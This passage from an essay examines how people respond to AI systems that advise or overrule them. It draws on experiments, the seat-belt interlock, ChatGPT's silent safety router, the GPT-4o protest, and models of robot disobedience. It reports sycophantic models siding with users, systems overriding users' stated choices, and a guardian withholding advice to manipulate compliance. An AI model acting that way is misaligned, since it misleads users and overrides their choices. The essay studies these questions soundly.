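Harari and Amir cite this finding as evidence that unrequested help hurts more when the AI is highly knowledgeable. But Diebel and colleagues measured the users' knowledge of AI, not the AI's knowledge, so their result is weak evidence about how people respond to a superior AI. It suggests that understanding AI won't necessarily make people comfortable with its interventions, although knowing about AI is different from living with a guardian for years. The sample was small, and many people would dislike being told they are slow, even by a person.

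*The New Social Image* (2026), a study of AI in the workplace, reports that people generally felt more ownership of their work, and found it more meaningful and satisfying, when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. If that holds outside work, a more capable guardian could improve people's lives in most respects but make those lives feel less their own.

### Being told what to do

A guardian would also have to tell people when they are about to make a mistake. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested three ways of doing this with 158 Americans. In one scenario, participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to eat better, but now planned to eat a large fast-food meal. They told a chatbot about the meal, and it tried to change their minds.

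A *direct* chatbot told participants what not to do and what to do instead. A *polite* one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third used what Cox and colleagues call *verbal leakage*. It appeared to let a criticism slip out, then corrected itself and made a milder suggestion. Participants rated their reactions on 7-point scales and said whether they would change their plans.

| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
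|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers stating an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The direct chatbot angered participants more than the polite one did, by 0.70 standard deviations, which is a larger difference than earlier research on forceful wording would suggest. But the direct chatbot gave no reasons for its advice, while the other two could. Some participants may have objected to getting an unexplained order, in which case a blunt guardian that explained itself would provoke less anger.

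One participant who had talked to the direct chatbot wrote, "I don't want a technological parent," and wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct." So at least some people would probably resent a guardian even if it were always right.

In the scenarios, participants had also already decided to follow the recommendations, so the chatbot was only holding them to their own decision, but they still did not welcome its orders. Unlike people who write self-binding directives, they had not asked anyone to do this.

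Many participants found the polite chatbot bland, and some said they would forget its advice. A few wanted it to be firmer. Several people liked being "called out" by the chatbot that let criticisms slip. One wrote, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it." A guardian could use that feeling to change people's behavior, but Deci and Ryan associate obeying out of guilt with poorer well-being.

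Participants found the direct chatbot less persuasive on public matters, such as voting or sustainable travel, than on personal ones, such as diet or sleep (2.39 compared with 2.84). One said it "had no place" in pushing them to vote. People may therefore tolerate more pressure from a guardian about their diet than about politics, even though their diet mainly affects themselves.

These findings come from two short conversations about imaginary plans, so no participant had to give up an actual burger. People who really wanted one might have been angrier, and might have ignored the polite chatbot regardless of what they said in the survey.

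### An adviser that sometimes says nothing

A guardian could give less advice, as well as wording it more carefully. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about imaginary personal finances, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They picked an option, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer.

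The AI advised one group on every decision but withheld advice from the other group on two decisions in the middle of the session. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not have the same influence. Among the 115 participants who rated their financial skills highest, 38.2 percent of answers changed to match the advice when the AI had always spoken, compared with 53.3 percent when it had sometimes stayed silent. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4 and 68.1 percent, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

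Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than increased it. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where self-rated experts had started with a poor answer. At first, acceptance was similar in the group that always received advice (57 percent) and the group from which the AI sometimes withheld it (61 percent). Later, it fell to 41 percent in the first group but was 67 percent in the second. The advice was sound throughout, so better advice would not have prevented the decline.

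Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of weighing each recommendation against their own judgment. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes said nothing (2.14 compared with 2.64 on a 5-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance, which leaves most of the increase unexplained.

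Constant advice may also have been more annoying. The first group got a recommendation to switch to another good option in cases where the second group got no advice, even if the participant had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that experts who encountered more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few experts, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Irena, who is proud of how she manages money, might therefore listen to her system more if it didn't comment on every purchase. Tomas has lost confidence in his own judgment and might feel abandoned if his system stopped giving advice. A guardian would have to learn whether a person was more like Irena or Tomas, and might have to treat the same person differently in different parts of life.

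The researchers told participants that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, but they chose at random when it would be silent. Participants could not tell. A guardian might likewise leave people alone occasionally just to make them more compliant, and they would take this as respect for their judgment.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Letting people adjust an algorithm's advice may be another easy way to win their cooperation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast students' test scores. Participants could use a statistical model that was imperfect but generally more accurate than they were. They were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little further difference.

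In 2023 Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova partly replicated this result. They also found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could choose which type to train. Choosing which information went into it did not make them more willing, and control over both the algorithm and the final answer worked no better than control over just one.

Tomas's system could apply this by letting him move its spending limits up or down by 5 percent. He might cooperate more, and the system would keep almost all of its control. But if people cooperate as much when they can make only tiny adjustments as when they can make large ones, their cooperation is very weak evidence of how much control they have. The participants were also forecasting strangers' scores, and people may want more than a 5 percent adjustment when the decision is about their own savings.

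### Telling people what they need to hear

Many AI systems avoid giving unwelcome advice by agreeing with the user, which is called sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that their responses endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people's responses did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models' responses sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

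Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving AI became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a 7-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. Yet they trusted the AI more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13 percent higher.

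People don't seem to recognize this kind of flattery easily. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and critical AIs as equally objective. In another of its experiments, some participants thought a reply came from a person and others knew it came from an AI. Those who knew trusted the reply less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

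The experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral AI, so they can't show whether flattery raised trust or criticism lowered it. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been less willing to apologize because they had nothing to apologize for. The other two experiments used conflicts in which Reddit users had agreed that the person was wrong, and flattery had larger effects there, in the same direction.

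The 13 percent difference implies that participants who met the critical AI still rated their likelihood of returning at roughly 4.7 out of 7, so one conversation in which a guardian gave needed but unwelcome criticism would not drive most people away. But if people could switch guardians, each criticism would give them a reason to try a more agreeable one, and a company that wanted to keep its customers would have a reason to offer one.

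A friendly manner might not help much. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the AI sounded warm or machinelike, and its tone didn't significantly affect whether people intended to return to it. This seems to conflict with Cox and colleagues' finding that politeness reduces anger. Perhaps people mind an order less if it sounds like a suggestion, but still dislike being told that they treated a friend badly, however nicely someone says it.

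This favors a guardian that nobody can fire, like Hinton's, because it would not have to flatter people to keep its position. But developers also train AI models on users' ratings, which tend to reward agreement. A guardian trained that way might flatter people even if they could never leave it. It would then be a poor guardian, because it would probably tell Tomas the restaurant was a wonderful idea.

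People might be more willing to keep a candid guardian if they chose candor in advance. Cox and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could ask new users whether they want a blunt coach or a polite assistant, so that those who choose the coach expect criticism. None of these experiments tested whether people would keep the coach after it told them something they really didn't want to hear.

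## How users respond to deployed systems that guide or overrule them

People in the experiments on unwelcome advice could always ignore it. Outside the laboratory, machines have sometimes overruled their owners or paying users, and an early example was a car.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s, new American cars had seat belts, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a survey of drivers of cars from model years 1968 to 1971, in which 9 to 16 percent wore only a lap belt and 1 to 6 percent wore both lap and shoulder belts. Advertising campaigns had done little to increase belt use. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal car safety standards, therefore required an ignition interlock from August 15, 1973, in new cars without automatic protection such as air bags.

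The engine would start only if everyone in the front sat down before fastening their belts or pulling them out more than four inches. The order mattered because many drivers had silenced an earlier warning buzzer by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them. An alarm sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The interlock required drivers to wear belts, which reduce the risk of death in a car crash by about 45 percent for people in the front. At first, it raised belt use. In a study at 138 sites, 59 percent of drivers of 1974 cars were wearing a belt, compared with 28 percent of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. A second study, in 19 cities, found a rise from 28 to 67 percent. But belt use then fell as drivers learned to disconnect the interlock or get around it.

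The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote that 41 percent of drivers of 1974 cars, herself included, had found a way to bypass the seat-belt interlock. She attributed the figure to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but it may just be the share of drivers not wearing a belt, since 59 percent were wearing one. Merit Enterprises sold an override device for $4.98. Its advertisement, which is on NHTSA's website, was aimed at people who thought the decision to buckle up should be "made by you instead of Congress."

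According to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*, House members received so much angry mail that they voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement. The final law, enacted on October 27, 1974, prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or even a warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds. The rule had been in force for a little over 14 months.

So people successfully revolted against a machine that protected them from a real danger and was usually right. But it also made irritating mistakes. It could not tell a passenger from a bag of groceries or a bowling ball, so drivers had to put seat belts around their shopping, and they could not idle the engine without wearing a belt themselves. Some of the people who wrote to Congress may have minded these nuisances more than the loss of a choice, and a superior agent would avoid most such nuisances. The letters also came from people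 angry enough to write, while drivers who buckled up and thought no more about it left no record of their opinion.

In an experiment with rental cars, drivers wore seat belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder or interlock, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer and light, and 56 percent in cars with an interlock. The difference between the two systems was not significant. A third of the drivers in each of the equipped groups said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. In a separate study of privately owned cars, the buzzer made no detectable difference to belt use. These results suggest that people resist a system more when they have to live with it, so short experiments may underestimate how much they would resist a permanent guardian.

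### ChatGPT's unannounced switch

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot's manner sometimes changed mid-conversation. OpenAI had begun testing a router, software that decides which AI model answers each message. If a message seemed sensitive or emotional, the router could send it to a more cautious model, even if the user had picked a different one. The next message could go back to the user's choice. ChatGPT did not announce the switch, and according to The Decoder, users could find out only by asking which model was answering.

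Many ChatGPT subscribers were furious about a safety router they could not turn off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers" and wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." Nield compares the general feeling to having to watch television with the parental controls locked on when no children are in the house.

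Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave OpenAI's explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said that the other models could handle such conversations "with extra care" and compared the router to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to models that reason for longer. But users with a hard math problem want a better answer, whereas users confiding in a particular model may want that model, and the router gave them a different one for their own good.

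OpenAI had serious reasons to introduce the router. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reports that some models had encouraged users' delusions, and that the company faced a lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had first described the router as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress," a much narrower category than sensitive or emotional topics. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* points out that it was also unclear how emotional a message had to be to trigger a switch to another model. Messages from a grieving widow and from a man planning to kill himself might both trigger one.

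The router seems hard to reconcile with a principle Sam Altman endorsed that same autumn, to "treat adult users like adults." Altman said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, and he promised to relax some limits, including by allowing erotica for adults who had verified their age. Nearly a year later, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had repeatedly delayed this "adult mode" and no longer gave a launch date.

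In October 2025 OpenAI said it was still using the router for conversations that showed signs such as acute distress, but it is unclear whether the router works the same way today. The company has since been separating users by age. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a stricter version that avoids romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). An adult whom the system mistook for a teenager would presumably get that version too. OpenAI has also trained its ordinary models to be more careful, so adults can get more cautious responses without a switch between models that they could notice.

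This episode is closer to Hinton's proposal than the interlock was, because a system inferred something about people's state of mind, decided what would be good for them and acted without asking. But users complained for several reasons. Subscribers had lost a choice they were paying for, many thought the substitute model was worse, and some suspected OpenAI of protecting itself from lawsuits. They also objected to the secrecy. The experiments on restrictive policies suggested that people approve more of a restriction they barely notice, but the router shows that hiding a restriction can backfire. Users who discovered one hidden switch had reason to wonder whether it had happened in their other conversations too.

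Nobody knows how many users objected. Nield relies on Reddit threads and Bellan calls the reactions mixed, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time. Someone who received a calmer answer and never noticed the switch would not have posted about it.

There is also little public evidence on whether such measures help. In a later post, OpenAI reports that its models gave the intended safe response more often in simulated high-risk conversations, with a 39 percent improvement in suicide and self-harm cases for ChatGPT's default model at the time. These simulations measure what the model writes, but a real person might feel rebuffed by a safe answer and end the conversation.

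### The protest over GPT-4o

Seven weeks before the router, OpenAI had provoked a larger protest by replacing GPT-4o, which was known for its warm manner, with GPT-5. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for subscribers. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the 1,482 English posts on X, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025.

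About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend, partner or source of comfort, and about 13 percent described depending on it for work. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others objected to having no say, including one who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away the child's plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

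Lai then tested whether people who wrote about losing a choice were also more likely to protest in the language of rights, such as user rights, consent or a voice in how the platform is run. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice in any way, 27.7 percent used such language, compared with 14.9 percent of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that mentioned the loss explicitly or called it coercive, the risk ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97).

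Posts that mentioned lost choice were not significantly more or less likely to protest in terms of grief or betrayal. For posts with explicit or coercive language, the risk ratio for such protest was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96). People seem to have mourned the model to much the same degree whether or not they felt forced into the change.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about grief or betrayal |
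|---|---|---|---|
| None or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The higher risk ratio in the table depends on very few posts. Posts that explicitly mentioned the loss of choice, but without coercive words, were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. The whole difference comes from the 31 coercive posts, 16 of which mentioned rights. At the ordinary rate, about five would have, so the result depends on roughly 11 extra posts. The average account posted about four times, and a few prolific users could have written many of the 31.

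Lai identified both kinds of language by searching for set phrases. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change is already making a political complaint, so a mention of rights in the same post isn't surprising. The association is consistent with reactance but doesn't show that losing a choice caused the protest. The posts also came from a public campaign, where dramatic grief attracts attention, and the findings don't cover users who switched to GPT-5 and liked it.

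The removal of GPT-4o was mainly a product change, although some users experienced it as paternalism. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model, and companies often withdraw old products for reasons other than protecting users from themselves. The router is a better test because it overrode users' choices in order to protect them.

### People who ask to be told

Other users instead hand their decisions to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

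They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects. Suppose Ruth asks Claude about a quarrel with her daughter. If Claude agrees without evidence that the daughter wants the house, the conversation has potential for *reality distortion*. If Claude tells her which of them is the better person and she relies on that judgment, it has potential for *value judgment distortion*. If Claude writes an angry message and Ruth sends it unchanged, it has potential for *action distortion*.

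Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the research gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. People evidently seek this kind of guidance most often in areas where a guardian's decisions would be most personal.

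The researchers also looked for *authority projection*, in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose judgment ranks above their own. In mild cases, the user regards Claude as a mentor. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. In these, some users called Claude "Master" or "Daddy," asked permission for everyday decisions, or wrote things like "you know better than me." A few of these users had chosen something close to Hinton's arrangement, with an AI as the parent.

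Some of these users may have been playing, since the flagged conversations included role-play. In other flagged conversations, the user demanded that the AI call *them* master. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be acting on her own values, and so may a user who follows Claude's advice.

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 Claude interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 79.8 percent got a thumbs-up overall, and the rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. Differences in topic could partly explain this, because a programmer notices at once when Claude's code doesn't run, but bad advice about a marriage may look fine for months. However, the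 researchers found a consistent pattern within individual topics.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them mostly kept those beliefs, and their ratings stayed high. A guardian that judged its success by its wards' approval would therefore discover some of its mistakes too late and miss others entirely.

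Signs of regrettable or misaligned action appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.018 percent. The true number is probably higher, because someone who loses a friend over a message is unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot. The study can't show how often people were glad they had followed Claude's advice, or whether they would have sent something worse without it.

The user ratings come from people who chose to click a button, and Anthropic thinks they overrepresent both very good and very bad conversations. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), it could still have counted many mild cases as moderate. The 8 percent figure is therefore rough, and it is closer to 9.5 percent in a chart in Anthropic's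 summary. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether a user who asked for a script in December could still write her own messages in June.

People can also disagree about whether a reply disempowers the user. In one artificial example from a further test, a user with a deadline, a pile of laundry and no lunch asks the AI to "just decide for me." One reply orders the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The grading model classified the first reply as supporting disempowerment. Under self-determination theory, however, a tired person who freely asks for an order and agrees with it may still be acting autonomously. The request would be more worrying if the person made it every day for a year.

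### Guidance sought and guidance imposed

One explanation for both patterns is that people welcome guidance they ask for but resist guidance imposed on them. This fits Anthropic's account of its data, which found that people asked Claude "what should I do?" and accepted the answer, without Claude pushing them in some direction. Tomas might ask his system every morning what to do with his savings and obey it for years, yet be outraged if it canceled a single order.

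The GPT-4o protest supports this explanation. Many of the protesters were already deeply attached to an AI, and one wrote, "He's my everything." They resisted OpenAI's decision because they wanted to keep relying on the companion they had chosen, not because they wanted more independence. The router likewise interrupted people while they were confiding in a particular model. The same person can therefore give themselves over to an AI and still resist anyone who interferes with it.

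But people sometimes accept protection they never asked for. The Transportation Research Board describes a 1978 survey in which Americans preferred, by two to one, a government requirement for automatic crash protection in new cars to policies that would force people to wear seat belts. Congress later made air bags compulsory, and they proved popular. Air bags are as much an imposition as the interlock, but drivers don't have to do anything differently. This suggests that people object mainly to protection that gets in the way of what they are doing.

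The kind of obstacle matters too. In a later study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, about 80 percent of participants found it acceptable to have an interlock on the gearshift, which would let them start the engine but not drive off without a belt. Only 32 percent favored one on the ignition, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. (These two questions were not quite the same, since people may accept something they don't favor.)

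State laws also imposed seat belts on drivers, and belt use rose from 14 percent in 1984, when New York passed the first such law, to 62 percent in 1992. Drivers could still start the car unbelted and risk a fine, which may have made the laws easier to tolerate than a machine that left them no choice. The increase shows that more drivers complied, partly because of heavy enforcement, but it doesn't show that they endorsed the laws.

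People also sometimes become unhappy with guidance they asked for. One of Claude's users later complained, "you made me do stupid things," although Claude could not have made anyone send a message. After a bad outcome, people may feel that the adviser took over, even if they invited it to. An AI guardian that acted only when invited would probably still get some of the blame for its wards' failures.

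Another difficulty is that Claude's users may have liked being agreed with more than being guided. Flattery was the most common way conversations risked distorting people's view of reality, and in the sycophancy experiments people trusted an AI more when it took their side. A preference for agreement explains less about action distortion, where users typically asked for complete scripts or decisions. Those conversations also got above-average ratings, so some people do seem to like handing over decisions, at least at first.

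The two patterns may also come from different people. Nobody has followed the same users to see whether those who ask Claude to run their lives would object if it overruled them. The protesters in Lai's study used 381 accounts, and fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential for any one kind of distortion. Perhaps most people follow some of the advice they ask for and ignore the rest, without protesting or giving up control.

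A company could directly test whether imposition causes users' objections by offering something like OpenAI's router to three groups. The first could turn it on themselves, the second would find it already on but could turn it off, and the third would have no choice. For a fair comparison, the company would have to assign people at random and count everyone in the first group, including those who never turned the router on. If the third group objected more to the same cautious answers, the imposition would be responsible. The company would also have to check months later which group was coping better, instead of just counting complaints.

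If people do resist guidance much less when they ask for it, they could come to live under something like Hinton's AI mother without anyone imposing it. They would ask an assistant what to say to their children, then what to do about their jobs, and eventually whether to shower or eat first, which one of Claude's users has asked. They could dismiss the assistant at any time, so it would never be a guardian in the strict sense. But they might not want to dismiss it, since the people who mourned GPT-4o were also technically free to leave and they campaigned to get it back.

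## Acting on inferred rather than stated wishes

An assistant that people consult about everything will learn a lot about what they want, including things they have never told it. Ruth, who is 68, has told her AI system to sell her house, but has also canceled three viewings and planted fruit trees. The system can follow her instruction or act on its inference that she wants to stay.

### Fred and the two boxes

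In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for looking past people's words. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

A helper could act on Fred's wish for the diamond by advising him to ask for box B or letting him look inside both boxes, either of which would leave the choice to him. The helper could also take the choice away from him by handing him box B, destroying box A, or secretly moving the diamond into box A. In the last case, Fred would get both the box he asked for and the diamond, and would go on thinking he was good at guessing.

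Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person's present self and an extrapolated wish by how hard the wish would be to explain to that person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Fred's wish for box B is very close to his present self. The wish Ruth would have after another year of grieving is probably further from hers.

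Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful friend should stop at the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." But Yudkowsky does not apply this rule to a superintelligence. Suppose a genie explains that Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop talking back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred.

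Whether a superior agent should defer to Fred depends on why his friends should. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives in the name of helping them. A reliably benevolent superior agent would have neither fault, so on this reasoning it would not need to defer. But if friends should defer because the decision belongs to Fred, the agent should too, however good it is. Fei-Fei Li's appeal to dignity suggests she would take this view.

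Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's larger proposal, applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would also consider the kind of people they wished to be. Unlike Hinton's AI mother, Yudkowsky's AI would not manage the details of people's lives. He suggested that it set a few background rules that people could understand. He also wanted distant extrapolated wishes to carry more weight in preventing actions than in requiring them. For example, if our far wiser future selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but not to make people eat them.

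He added in the essay that some of this was already obsolete, and he reclassified these safeguards as guesses about what would make a nice place to live. Nobody has built a system that can extrapolate a person's wishes in this way. Computer scientists have made more progress on machines that infer wishes from what people do.

### When a disobedient robot does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow its owner's orders and when it should follow its own estimate of what she wants. It uses mathematics and computer simulations, with no human participants.

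In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to do something, and the robot decides whether to obey. Each possible action has features, such as how much it costs and how long it takes. The value of an action to the person is a weighted sum of its features:

value(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Each φ is the amount of a feature the action has, and each θ is how much the person cares about that feature. She knows her own weights and the robot doesn't. She also makes mistakes. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to

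exp(value(a) / β),

where β measures how erratic she is. Suppose she has two options, worth 2 and 1. She orders the better one about 73 percent of the time if β is 1, and about 62 percent of the time if β is 2. As β approaches zero she is always right, and as it grows her orders become random.

The robot infers her weights from her orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, and then does whatever the estimated weights favor. One mistaken order gives it little information, but over hundreds of orders the mistakes average out, and its estimate of what she wants can become more accurate than any single order.

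Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts optimally on its model of what a person wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided the model is correct. This is because the robot can always choose to obey, and disobeys only when what it has seen so far suggests that another action is better. The two robots do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

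The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Tomas orders an investment in his friend's restaurant partly because he cares about his friend, but his system's model includes only returns and safety. The restaurant has a lower expected return than an index fund and is much riskier. Under that model, the order would make sense only if Tomas liked losing money, so the system concludes that he has made a mistake.

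In the simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm, making the robots more obedient but still better than one that always obeyed. A guardian that overlooks some of what a person cares about is therefore more dangerous than one that also considers things that don't matter to them.

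Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect errors in its model of the person. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could have accounted for them. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others' performance in the long run. Similarly, a system that can't explain Tomas's orders should first consider that its model of him may be wrong.

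In the model, an action has the same value whether the person chose it or the robot overruled her, so disobedience harms her only if the robot is wrong. If people care about deciding for themselves, that wish is also a missing feature, and a robot built on this model would overrule them too often. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

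### What an override has to be worth

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the harm of being overruled matters. Suppose Tomas faces 100 choices, each between a right option and a wrong one. He chooses correctly 80 percent of the time and his system 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas right | 72 | 8 |
| Tomas wrong | 18 | 2 |

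Tomas and the system disagree in 26 of 100 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69 percent. If it overrules him whenever they disagree, he ends up with 90 right choices instead of 80, but in 8 cases it forces him to give up a right choice. The system is correct nine times out of ten overall but wrong in almost a third of the cases where it intervenes, because most of its correct choices are ones Tomas would have made anyway.

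Now let a right choice be worth 1 and let each override cost Tomas c, whether or not the system was right. Overruling him pays only if

10 − 26c > 0,

which means that c must be below about 0.38. More generally, if Tomas is right with probability p and the system with a higher probability q, the limit on c is

(q − p) / (p + q − 2pq).

The limit rises to 0.92 if the system is right 99 percent of the time, and to exactly 1 if it is always right. So even a guardian that never made a mistake should leave Tomas alone in matters where being overruled is worse for him than being wrong.

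Nobody has measured c, but the earlier experiments on how much people value deciding for themselves bear on it. The average participant would keep a decision unless someone else could make it worth roughly 9 to 18 percent more. Tomas's system makes his choices worth 12.5 percent more (0.9 instead of 0.8), which is within that range, so some people would accept its control and others would refuse. However, those participants were valuing decisions they handed over entirely. If Tomas minds the system's authority even when it agrees with him, c counts 100 times instead of 26, and the limit falls to 0.10.

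The harm to Tomas from being overridden, c, should be greater when a choice is important to his identity, when the system doesn't hear him out, or when it seems arbitrary. It could be negative for a choice as dreadful as the one the French parents were spared. It may also grow with the number of overrides. A single canceled order is an annoyance, but if Tomas is overridden in every part of his life and learns that his decisions don't matter, the thousandth override could harm him more than the first. Lost skills also count toward c, and he may not notice losing them.

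The system could also advise Tomas instead of overruling him. Suppose he takes its advice in half the cases where they disagree, regardless of whether it is right. He gains 9 right choices and loses 4, so he is 5 points better off without any overrides. Overruling him is better than advising him only if 10 − 26c is more than 5, so c must be below 0.19. If he can tell good advice from bad even slightly, the limit is lower.

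### How well relatives guess

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which choice is right. Medical researchers can partly test this assumption by asking patients what treatment they would want and checking whether other people guess correctly. These guesses matter because when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors usually turn to a *surrogate*, often a spouse or an adult child, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

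*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes with the patient beforehand.

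If people who have known someone for 40 years are wrong about that person's wishes a third of the time, love and familiarity are poor substitutes for asking. An AI mother would not know what Ruth wanted just because it felt affection for her.

Yet many patients would let others override their stated wishes. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer for the patient's good. Thirty-nine percent would allow none, 31 percent would allow complete leeway, and the rest were in between.

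Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues (2000), in *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions*, found even more willingness to hand over the decision. They analyzed answers from two groups of American hospital patients who had said whether they wanted doctors to try to revive them if their hearts stopped. Of the 513 older patients, 70.8 percent said that if they became unable to decide, they would rather have their family and doctor make the decision than have their own stated preference followed. Of the 646 seriously ill patients, 78.0 percent said the same.

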